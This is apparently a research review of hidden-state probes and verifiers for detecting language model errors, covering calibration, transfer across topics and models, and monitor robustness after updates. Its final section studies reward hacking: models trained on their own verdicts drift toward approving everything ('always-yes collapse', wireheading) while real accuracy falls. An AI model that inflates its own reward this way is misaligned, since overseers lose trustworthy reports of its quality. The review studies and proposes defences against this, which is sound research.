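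Fine-tuning the model itself ran into the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It therefore refused questions that led to associated errors about as often as questions it got right. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those questions to only 33%.

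Associated errors made up 16% of all errors in this dataset, but about 29% among the most popular third of subjects and about 1% among the least popular. A test set full of obscure facts will therefore overstate how well a probe works on questions about well-known people and places.

Sampling several answers doesn't solve the problem either, because a model can repeat the same error across samples. Agreement between samples is a common stand-in for accuracy, and by that measure a repeated error counts as correct. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but just as many consistent ones or more. All four types of detector in the study performed poorly on consistent errors. Adding a second model's hidden states improved detection, because different models often repeat different errors. This supports the case for an outside judge, although the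 judge here also used internal signals.

### Three ways for a reasoning trace to fail

A long reasoning trace can go wrong even when the model recalls nothing false. The problem may be too hard for the model, one bad step may ruin an attempt that was going well, or the model may make a mistake it would avoid on another try. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues measured which of these failures a probe detects.

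They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and about 36,000 hard maths problems, with 144,000 traces from each model. They divided each wrong trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. From the start of the trace and from about every second step, they had the model write 8 or 16 new continuations and recorded the share $\hat p_t$ that reached the right answer. The best chance still available at step $t$ is

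$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} \hat p_{t'}$$

The maximum includes later steps because a low share may be bad luck, and a high share at a later step shows that the trace was still recoverable. Suppose the share is 0.50 at the start and 0.38, 0.63, 0.13, 0 and 0 after steps 1 to 5. The best available chance is then 0.63 through step 2, 0.13 at step 3, and 0 from step 4 on. With a threshold of 0.1, step 4 is the fatal step.

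A trace is a capability gap if $V_t^*$ is at or below 0.1 from the start, and a near miss if it stays above 0.1 to the end. In the remaining traces, one step partway through makes recovery unlikely.

Subhnil and colleagues trained a small transformer on the frozen model's hidden states to predict whether the final answer was right. The next table shows how many wrong traces this verifier missed by giving them a final score of at least 0.5.

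| Type of wrong trace | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Ruined by one step | 38% | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The probe most often caught errors that another attempt might have fixed. A plausible reason is that after a near miss, the model's continuations still reach the right answer at least occasionally, and its hidden states may reflect that uncertainty. After an error it can't recover from, the model may show no more uncertainty than it does on a correct solution.

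Part of the gap between ruined traces and near misses has other causes. When Subhnil and colleagues controlled for the trace's length, the problem's difficulty, the answer's position and the chance of success at the start, the gap fell from about 35 percentage points to 12.5 for the larger model, and from 22 to 3.7 for the smaller one.

The labels also depend on the length limit for continuations, which was 4,096 tokens, compared with about 16,000 for the original traces. A hard problem may need more than 4,096 tokens from the start, so the model might have solved some of the problems labeled as capability gaps with a higher limit. The hidden states were also stored incorrectly. For about half of the traces, the state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one, so the probe may have missed some errors because it didn't receive the final step's state.

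The probe's overall performance does not show these differences, since its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the reasoning text reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to count only a lead of at least 0.05 as evidence that the probe used information in the hidden states, and the probe's lead was smaller than that for both models.

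Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, also found that adding hidden states gave small gains over a strong baseline, a detector that already combined the available information about the output. AUROC rose by 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

### How a calibrated verifier can miss most errors

The probe for the 8-billion-parameter model had an ECE of only 0.024, yet it missed about 78% of wrong traces. Both can be true because only 17% of the traces were wrong, and ECE averages over right and wrong traces with similar scores.

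A verifier can have an ECE of zero and still miss most errors. Suppose it scores 1,000 traces, of which 830 are right. It gives 950 traces a score of 0.86, and 817 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a score of 0.26, and 13 of those are right. Both scores match the observed accuracy exactly, so ECE is zero. But 133 of the 170 wrong traces have a score of 0.86, so a cut-off of 0.5 misses 78% of the errors.

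Calibration also doesn't limit which kinds of errors receive high scores. If a verifier is calibrated, 14% of the traces it scores at 0.86 are wrong, but ECE is the same whether those traces are near misses or were ruined by one step. Telling these apart requires labels for the type of error, which few evaluations have.

A higher cut-off would catch more errors. If missing an error is nine times as bad as rejecting a right answer, the best cut-off for a calibrated score is 0.9 instead of 0.5. But in the example, a cut-off of 0.9 would reject all 1,000 traces. The verifier's scores are calibrated, but they don't separate most of the wrong traces from the right ones.

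### What the training labels bring out

The preference for near misses depends on the labels used to train the probe, so it isn't a fixed property of the hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same states, but for wrong traces they replaced the label of 0 with the share of continuations that succeeded. In pairs of one ruined trace and one near miss from the 8-billion-parameter model, the original probe scored the ruined trace higher 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second probe.

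Hidden states therefore contain information about whether a trace is still recoverable, and training determines how a probe uses it. The new labels push the probe towards this order because near misses, unlike ruined traces, keep a success rate above 0.1 to the end. The two probes also differed in which steps they could attend to, how they weighted those steps and how long they were trained, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal. The second probe was slightly worse at telling right traces from wrong ones, which was the original task.

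Finding the fatal step was harder. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a length rule, which always picks a step at the same fraction of the trace's length, regardless of content. The rule works fairly well because fatal steps typically come 70% to 75% of the way through. For the smaller model, the rule's guess was within two steps of the fatal one in 46.9% of ruined traces. A probe trained specifically to find the fatal step came that close in 46.3%, and it scored lower than the rule in all ten training runs.

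Averaging five of these probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one set-up, while the 1.7-point lead in another could have been chance. For the larger model, Subhnil and colleagues tested only a probe trained on success rates, which scored 42.9% compared with 50.3% for the rule. The fatal steps are uncertain because each estimate rests on 4 to 16 continuations, which limits how well any method could score. Still, a probe with a good AUROC may not find where a solution went wrong.

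### Confidence stated during reasoning

A simpler way to look for the faulty step is to have the model state its confidence after each one. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested this on four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. After every step of a maths solution, each model stated how confident it was in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5, which saw a reference solution but not the stated confidences, marked the first wrong step in each solution. On an existing test set, it had found the exact step in 85% of the wrong solutions.

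Across 2,017 traces with errors, confidence hardly moved at the first wrong step. The models' average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9% at that step. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more in 8.7% of Llama's errors and in at most 1.6% of the other models' errors. Because errors accumulate, step number alone had an AUROC of about 0.7 for predicting whether a solution had already gone wrong. When Theron compared only steps with the same number, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561.

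This is much worse than the AUROC of 0.74 that Kumaran and colleagues found for Gemma's stated confidence in its trivia answers. One reason may be that Theron kept only problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, which removed much of the variation in difficulty that raises AUROC elsewhere. The models, the task and the confidence scale also differed.

The models did respond to doubt from outside, and could sometimes repair an error they hadn't flagged. Theron cut solutions off at the first wrong step, replaced the stated confidence with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Llama reached the right answer in 10.6% of attempts when the confidence was set to 95%, and in 20.8% when it was set to 10%. For Phi-4, the largest model, the share rose from 2.0% to 24.5%.

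But they also responded to false alarms. When Theron inserted the same low confidence after a correct step, Llama's share of right answers fell from 81.8% to 68.8%. Whether such warnings help overall depends on how often they are justified. If a warning raises accuracy by $\Delta_{\text{err}}$ after a wrong step and lowers it by $\Delta_{\text{ok}}$ after a correct one, the share of warnings that must be justified to break even is

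$$\pi^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{ok}}}{\Delta_{\text{err}} + \Delta_{\text{ok}}}$$

For Llama, the break-even share is 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. When instructed to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence fell below 50%, the models repaired more errors, but Llama also abandoned more correct work. With this instruction, the break-even share ranged from 20.5% for Phi-4 to 81.4% for Mistral.

Theron didn't compare stated confidence with token probabilities or hidden states at the faulty step. The models may have had no internal sign of the error, or one that the stated percentage didn't reflect. The second explanation is plausible because Cacioli and Xi and colleagues taught models to state a probe's score, but their experiments tested confidence in complete answers, not in single steps.

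## Does a trained verifier work on new subjects and new models?

A verifier can do well on its test set and still fail in use, because users ask about subjects missing from the training data and developers keep updating the base model. Whether a test reveals such failures depends on how the test data differ from the training data. The table uses a verifier trained on chemistry questions as an example.

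| What is new in the test | Example | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on the same topics | Other chemistry questions | The verifier only memorised particular questions |
| Topics | History questions in the same format | It only learned how often the base model is right about chemistry |
| Type of task | Multi-step maths problems | It relies on signs specific to recalling facts |
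| Base model | The same model after an update, or another model | It works only with one set of weights |

None of these tests rules out that the verifier only tells easy questions from hard ones.

### Accuracy and output consistency

Yax and colleagues tested their adapters and probes, which predict a model's accuracy before it answers, on new topics. They used ten models and five sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro with four and with ten options, medical exam questions with four, and arithmetic with four and with ten. They held out whole topics making up about a tenth of each set: computer science, history and philosophy from MMLU-Pro; ophthalmology, physiology and skin from the medical set; and multiplication by a one-digit number from arithmetic. They chose topics on which the models were about as accurate as on the rest, so that differences in difficulty would not distort the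 comparison.

The rise in correlation with accuracy, from 0.04 for untrained stated confidence to 0.73 for trained confidence, looks like successful transfer. But the trained confidence often followed something else, which Yax and colleagues call output consistency. For a question with $M$ options to which the model gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, it is

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j$$

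The entropy $H$ measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 1 if one option gets all the probability and 0 if every option gets the same share, regardless of which option is right. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the right option.

Suppose a question has four options and the model puts 0.94 on one wrong option and 0.02 on each of the others. The entropy is 0.29 and log 4 is 1.39, so consistency is 1 − 0.29/1.39, or about 0.79. Accuracy is 0.02. A verifier that tracks consistency approves this wrong answer, and it would give the same score if the 0.94 were on the right option.

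Training a verifier to predict accuracy can still produce this behaviour. If the favoured option is right on 80% of questions with this pattern of probabilities, and the verifier can't tell which ones, its best prediction for every such question, including the confident errors, is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.76.

On medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, tracked consistency (correlation 0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81). The confidence was close to the true accuracy on questions the model reliably got right, but far too high on many that it reliably got wrong. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although the model's accuracy on many questions was lower. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, so the verifier also gave low scores to errors the model made consistently.

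Most of the other models showed the same pattern. On MMLU-Pro and medical questions, trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy, by 0.12 on average, while on arithmetic the correlation with accuracy was stronger by 0.27. For multiple-choice questions, one pass through the untrained model is enough to calculate consistency, so a verifier that only tracks consistency adds little.

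Yax and colleagues also checked whether the probe was just picking up consistency from the end of the network, where the model forms its answer probabilities. They retrained everything with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but on medical questions Qwen's confidence still followed consistency (0.88) more closely than accuracy (0.76). On arithmetic, confidence no longer followed accuracy (0.86) more closely than consistency (0.88). The network therefore contains information about consistency well before the output, but tracking accuracy on arithmetic seems to need the later layers.

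### Distance from the training data and training time

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference between the medical and arithmetic results to how closely the test questions resemble the training data. Ophthalmology has little in common with surgery, but the held-out multiplications closely resemble the training questions, which included one-digit additions and two-digit multiplications.

"Training Language Models to Verify Their Own Answers from Internal Confidence Signals" tests every trained model on all five question sets. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic and consistency elsewhere, while the confidence of models trained on MMLU-Pro or medical questions tracked consistency everywhere, including on arithmetic. The paper also uses a separate text-embedding model to measure how far each test question was from its 100 nearest training questions.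 The greater this distance, the more closely trained confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

This correlation pools all the datasets, so part of it may come from the difference between arithmetic and the other subjects. Arithmetic also differs from medicine because it follows rules. After training on 108,000 calculations, the adapted network may have learned to work out the right answer, which would let it detect when the base model ranks a wrong one highest. Training on surgery questions can't teach it the facts of ophthalmology in the same way. Testing the network on new questions from the medical topics used in training would help separate the two explanations, but the experiment tested only held-out topics.

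Longer training didn't help with new topics. On every dataset, the verifier's confidence began tracking consistency early in training. On MMLU-Pro and medical questions, further training made confidence match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but confidence still tracked consistency on held-out topics. The verifier was learning how well the base model did on particular questions, and that knowledge didn't carry over to new topics.

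Yax and colleagues suggest that highly consistent errors may be undetectable from inside the model, because its false beliefs can be as firm as its true ones. We can't tell from their experiment whether this is right, because the verifier never saw an answer, whereas some of Gemma's errors were detectable from its hidden state after it answered.

### Probes moved from one dataset to another

Studies of ordinary probes on frozen models had already raised doubts about transfer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used ten datasets, including trivia, maths, film reviews and common-sense puzzles. They first found that a probe's performance depends heavily on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the probe works best at "Hartford" rather than at the end of the sentence. When training and test questions came from the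 same dataset, reading the exact answer instead of the last token raised AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths.

They then tested the probe from each dataset on the other nine. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but a score that needs no training, based on the lowest logit among the answer's tokens, usually did about as well, so the results don't necessarily show a universal truth signal. The probes clearly beat that score mainly when the training and test datasets required similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues couldn't explain one exception, in which a probe trained on trivia also worked on maths.

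Even the scores above 0.5 overstate how well the method would work in practice. Orgad and colleagues counted an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6, to allow for signals that reverse between datasets, and chose the layer and token that worked best on the dataset being tested. An operator would need labelled answers on the new subject to do either.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, had more success with an even simpler probe. They took the hidden state at the end of each question, before the model answered, and averaged these states separately for questions the model went on to get right ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). The score for a new question is its position along the line between the two averages:

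$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^\top w}{\|w\|}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. They fitted this direction on TriviaQA for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on other questions. For comparison, they trained a classifier on vectors from a text-embedding model, whose only input is the question. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

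| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used for training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Grade-school word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier was usually better on TriviaQA, but its performance dropped more on new subjects, so the hidden states held information that transferred better than the features of the question. On arithmetic, though, the stated confidence of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the hidden-state direction.

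The direction worked well on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" and failed only on word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the signal doesn't extend to mathematical reasoning, but the table supports a narrower claim. A probe trained on word problems worked on other word problems, so the hidden states contained a usable signal there too, but in a different direction. The labels may also have contributed to the failure. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the word problems, far fewer than models of this size usually solve when they write out their working, so the probe was predicting success under unusual conditions.

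The direction seems to measure confidence more than truth. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" had some of the lowest scores. Mistral 7B's claim that A. A. Milne was born in 1892 was among the highest-scoring wrong answers (he was born in 1882). This fits the finding that a verifier's ability to detect a model's confidence transfers more easily than its ability to detect whether the model is right.

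### True sentences and the model's own answers

Much of the early optimism about a general truth signal came from Azaria and Mitchell's set of true and false sentences, but many of the false ones were implausible. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment with LLaMA-2-7B and got an average accuracy of 82.8%, compared with the original 83.0%. They then built harder sets, choosing false sentences that the model itself found about as likely as the true ones. On these, the original kind of classifier was 74.5% accurate, and one trained on the harder sentences was 76.9% accurate. Implausible false sentences had therefore inflated the original accuracy, but the classifiers kept most of their ability to separate true from false.

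Transfer was much weaker on the model's own answers. Servedio and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of a set of trivia questions and kept the questions with about as many right answers as wrong ones. They trained the verifier on questions from all but one quiz website and tested it on the remaining site, repeating this for each site. Average accuracy was at most 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

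The result of this experiment probably reflects how the questions were chosen more than a failure to transfer, though it is often treated as a warning about transfer. The classifiers were trained and tested on questions from similar quiz sites. Keeping only questions with an even mix of answers removed the differences in difficulty, so recognising easy questions no longer helped.

Orgad and colleagues got better results on a similar task. They used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. In some categories of question, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over other ways of choosing. Their probe read the exact answer, while Servedio and colleagues followed Azaria and Mitchell in reading the last token, which may explain part of the difference.

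### Stronger results on new tasks

More varied training data seems to help. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on many datasets at once and found that they generalised to other tasks and domains. The paper presents this as evidence of a shared representation of truth. Gnosis also worked on MMLU-Pro, which it was not trained on, and ReProbe, trained only on maths, did comparatively well on planning problems.

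These results are compatible with the more pessimistic ones. A verifier that tracks how settled the model is will beat chance on most subjects, because models tend to be right more often when they are settled. To show that something more has transferred, a study must compare the verifier with an untrained signal on the new task, such as token probability, or score it separately on confident errors. Orgad and colleagues made the comparison with an untrained signal, and most of the apparent transfer disappeared.

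### Answers from a different model

A verifier may also have to judge answers from a model it wasn't trained on. The simplest method is to have the original base model read the other model's answer, then apply the verifier to the resulting hidden states. Gnosis probably judged answers from larger models in the same family this way. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) tested this method on trivia, with detectors built on several sizes of Qwen3 and on Gemma 3 12B. Each detector was trained on its own model's answers and then judged answers from the others. Detectors worked across model families, and their performance depended more on the size of the model reading the answer than on whether that model had written it. Small models were generally worse at judging the answers of stronger ones.

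Moving the verifier onto a different model is harder. The new model's vectors may have a different length, and even if the lengths match, the same entry may not mean the same thing in both models. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tried to translate between models by running neutral text through both, which required no new labels. It tested probes on tasks that included truthfulness and detecting malicious instructions. The most successful probes were a simple type with no settings to tune. A closer match between the two models' representations did not mean better transfer.

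### After the base model is updated

Most evidence about model updates comes from probes that companies use to monitor their models for unsafe content. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two chat models to detect properties such as harmful requests and personal information, then updated the models in twelve ways without changing the probes. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43%, and fine-tuning a quantised model in 54%.

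In most cases the information had moved, not vanished, because retraining a probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the loss. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new versions of the model and fits a map $A$ from the new hidden states to the old ones. The old probe $f$ then reads the mapped state:

$$\text{score} = f(A\,h_{\text{new}})$$

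This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the standard was fairly low, since a case counted as repaired once it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. In a smaller check, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. Verifiers usually read the answer, so they may suffer the larger loss too.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) confirms that fine-tuning harms probes more than quantisation does. Training Qwen2.5-7B on 256 examples of refusing requests lowered the performance of standard probes by 8.1 points. Probes that describe a hidden state by its similarity to a set of reference examples lost no more than 1.2 points on average.

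*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) seems to contradict these findings. Probes trained on four base models to detect unsafe prompts worked about as well on versions of those models trained to chat or reason. AUROC on the original type of prompt changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A rotation of that size does limited harm because the old direction still captures most of the difference (the cosine of 35 degrees is about 0.82).

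The two results are more compatible than they first appear. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming. Duan used the same set for the most stable of the four probes, which had a large drop in only 8% of tests, compared with 57% for the personal information probe. How well a probe keeps working after an update therefore depends heavily on what it detects.

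How well a probe transfers also depends on where it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between base models and their final, post-trained versions. The probes transferred with little loss when they read the text itself, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer.

Updating a model can also change which questions it gets right, and therefore the correctness labels for a verifier. None of these probes have this problem, because their labels stay the same after an update. A prompt that contains a phone number, for example, still contains it. Mapping the new hidden states onto the old ones may make them usable by the verifier again, but the old relation between those states and correctness may no longer hold.

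Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tested verifiers that predict correctness on versions of OLMo 3 7B saved at different points in its pre-training. One verifier was a small transformer that uses hidden states from the base model's layers to predict, from the question alone, how often the model will answer correctly. When trained on the version saved after 200,000 steps, it had an average AUROC of 0.764 on that version and 0.751 on the final version across six tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

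The score of a verifier built from LoRA adapters fell from 0.674 to 0.568. Liu and colleagues attribute this to an adapter learning corrections to particular weights, and those corrections no longer fitting as the weights change. If so, adapters like those of Yax and colleagues would probably need retraining after each substantial update.

On a second model, Apertus-8B, a hidden-state verifier trained on an early version also scored lower on the final version than one trained on the final version itself (0.743 compared with 0.786). All these versions come from pre-training, so the comparison doesn't show whether a verifier would still work after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

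Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between hidden states and correctness doesn't depend on the model's specific weights. A simpler explanation is that hard questions stay hard throughout training, so a verifier that ranks questions by difficulty keeps a good AUROC. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They added random noise to the weights of one version of OLMo, which cut its average success rate from 49.8% to 29.2%. The verifier still ranked the questions well, with its AUROC falling from 0.789 to 0.760, but it missed most of the model's decline, because its predicted success rate fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%. An operator who used its scores as probabilities would have needed newly graded answers to notice the error.

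## What happens when a model's own verdicts train the model?

A verifier's scores can also help train the base model. Researchers use them as an extra training objective, as a baseline, or as the reward itself. The choice matters because a model that sets its own reward can raise it by judging more leniently.

When training includes an extra objective for judging answers, as in LaSeR, RLCR and the verification training that Chen and colleagues tested, an outside checker supplies the correctness labels. Approving a wrong answer lowers the model's reward or raises its loss, so training discourages leniency.

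A baseline is a prediction of how much reward the model will earn on a problem. Training subtracts it from the actual reward to reduce random variation in the updates. Because the reward still comes from the checker, an overoptimistic baseline can't make a wrong answer count as right, though it can make learning noisier.

Using the verdict as the reward removes this protection. Suppose a model writes ten answers and four are right. If it judges them accurately, its average reward is 0.4. It can raise the average to 0.5 by getting a fifth answer right or by accepting one of the wrong ones. The gradient of the expected reward has a term for each route:

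$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

The first term makes highly rated answers more likely, and the second raises the ratings of answers the model already writes. With an outside checker, $R$ doesn't depend on the model's weights $\theta$, so the second term is zero. Standard algorithms such as GRPO treat the reward as a fixed number and compute only the first term, so they don't directly train the model to judge leniently. But if the model uses the same weights to write and judge answers, every update also changes the judge. When the judge happens to become more lenient, the average reward rises and nothing in the training corrects the change.

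Outside labels prevent this, but they don't prevent every shortcut. *V1* describes two shortcuts that appeared when one model was trained with true correctness labels to both write and score solutions. In one, the verifier gave every solution a safe middle score such as 0.5. *V1* fixed this by rewarding only scores near 0 or 1. That presumably harms calibration, because a verifier that is 60% sure now gets the most reward by reporting near-certainty. In the other, the model could start writing empty solutions, because these are easy to mark as wrong.

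### Always-yes collapse

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, studied self-set rewards on instructions with several requirements. A language model first turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For a request to write three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the checklist asks about the number of bullet points, the subject and the forbidden word. A verifier answers each question separately, and the reward is the share of requirements met:

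$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho(x, y, c_k)$$

Here $\rho$ is 1 if the verifier finds that answer $y$ meets criterion $c_k$ and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3.

Dash and colleagues started with a version of Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, that had been further trained on maths and code. It scored 73.9% on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check exactly. They then trained it using its own verdicts as the reward. By step 400, its IFEval score had fallen to 55.1%, while the reward had risen. They call this always-yes collapse because the verifier drifts towards approving every answer on every criterion.

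They give two causes. The first is correlated errors, meaning that the model tends to overrate the kinds of answers it tends to write, so a verifier that does well on a fixed test set may do badly on the answers it has to judge in training. The second is the shared weights, which let an update raise the reward without improving the answers.

In another experiment, the starting model acted as a separate verifier whose weights didn't change. The trained model scored 73.8% after 200 steps, almost exactly where it began. The starting model's weakness as a verifier can therefore explain why training brought no gain. The damage in the other run probably came from letting the verifier change, although the two runs differed in length.

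### Remedies for over-approval

Soft-SVeRL adds three safeguards. The simplest is to sample several verdicts on each criterion, which makes the reward less noisy and shows how much the verdicts agree.

The model also trains as a verifier on labelled examples. Some come from a fixed set with known labels, which anchors what counts as meeting a criterion. Others are replayed from the model's own recent answers, with labels based on its repeated verdicts. An example is labelled positive if at least 75% of the verdicts on a criterion are "yes" and negative if at most 37.5% are. Training leaves out the cases in between. Positive labels require stronger agreement than negative ones because false approvals do the most harm.

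The last safeguard is a penalty on approvals. Its justification comes from asking how a verifier's scores should change so that a model trained on them would write better answers. If $r_k$ is the probability of approving criterion $k$, and $\beta$ sets how closely the trained model must stay to the original, the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\beta K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{good answers}}\big[\nabla r_k\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model's answers}}\big[\nabla r_k\big]\Big)$$

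Approval should rise on answers known to be good and fall on answers the model writes itself. Dash and colleagues apply the penalty only to answers that failed at least one criterion and received at least one "yes" verdict, because penalising every approval would also discourage deserved ones.

This selection has two weaknesses. First, if an answer is about Paris and has three bullet points, as required, but uses the forbidden word "travel", the published algorithm also penalises the justified approvals of the subject and the bullet points. Second, the verifier's own verdicts determine which answers count as failures, so the penalty disappears once the verifier approves everything. The penalty can therefore slow a collapse but not reverse a complete one, which only the examples with known labels could do.

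The next table shows IFEval scores after 100 steps of training.

| Safeguards | Verdicts per criterion | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples, penalty weight 0.5 | 3 | 74.77% |
| Labelled examples, penalty weight 0.1 | 3 | 75.56% |
| Labelled and replayed examples | 3 | 76.27% |
| Labelled and replayed examples | 8 | 77.02% |

The lighter penalty worked better, which is consistent with the heavier one suppressing justified approvals. Adjacent rows differ by less than one percentage point, or about four prompts. The runs also ended at step 100, before the reported collapse at step 400, so they don't show that the safeguards last.

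Outside verifiers helped far more than the model's own verdicts. With gpt-oss-20B as a frozen judge, the same base model reached 84.2% after 500 steps, and with gpt-oss-120B it reached 85.0%. Exact rule-based checking gave 88.9%. Some of the difference comes from longer training, but with gpt-oss-20B as the judge, the model had already reached 82.4% after 200 steps.

### Training without outside labels

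Soft-SVeRL still relies on some known labels. Other methods use none and reward a model for signs of its own confidence, such as agreement with the majority of its answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that every such reward tested on large training sets eventually led to collapse. Even the most stable settings collapsed by about 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote run, the reward's accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another, the share of right answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

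With majority voting, the reward rises when the model's answers become more uniform, whether or not they are right. There is no separate verdict that could become lenient. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why this can end with a model giving the same answer to every problem. Training on one problem strengthens the answer that is already most common for it. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, this training also makes that answer slightly more likely on other problems, where it may then win more votes.

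With $N$ problems, settling on a separate answer to each slows in proportion to $1/N$, but the shared drift doesn't slow. In Ding's simplified model, the drift wins once the number of problems exceeds roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

Here $\lambda$ is how strongly the problems are coupled, $\delta$ is the small random imbalance that starts the drift, and $G$ is smaller for models that start more confident. So when coupling is stronger, fewer problems are needed to cause collapse. In a small transformer, removing the shared direction of change prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Ding's account may not fully apply to large models, where the coupling is harder to isolate.

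Models that write explicit grades show a milder version of the problem. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks. When the models' own grades set the reward, the grades rose without matching gains in accuracy, especially in summarisation, where quality is more ambiguous. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, but some overconfidence remained.

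*Checking the Checkers* reports that true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random. Methods that add no outside information, such as true labels, only delayed collapse, and they can't correct a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

### Probes as rewards, with a frozen reader

If the danger comes from a judge that changes along with the model, one remedy is to freeze the judge. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, takes this approach, using probes to reduce false claims in long answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT.

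Prasad and colleagues started with about 20,000 questions on subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims in the model's answers and checked them with web search. The researchers used the results as labels to train two probes, one to find claims and one to estimate whether each was false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model can keep, withdraw or correct it. Two more probes score the withdrawals and corrections, and their scores form the main part of the reward.

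The reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text, and the probes also stay fixed during training. The model being trained can therefore raise its reward only by changing the text it writes, not by changing its own hidden states. This makes the frozen copy and its probes an external verifier in the sense used here, although the trained model started from the same weights as the copy. The original model also rates whether each response is clear and on topic. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by these ratings, which lowers the reward for meaningless text that happens to score highly on a probe.

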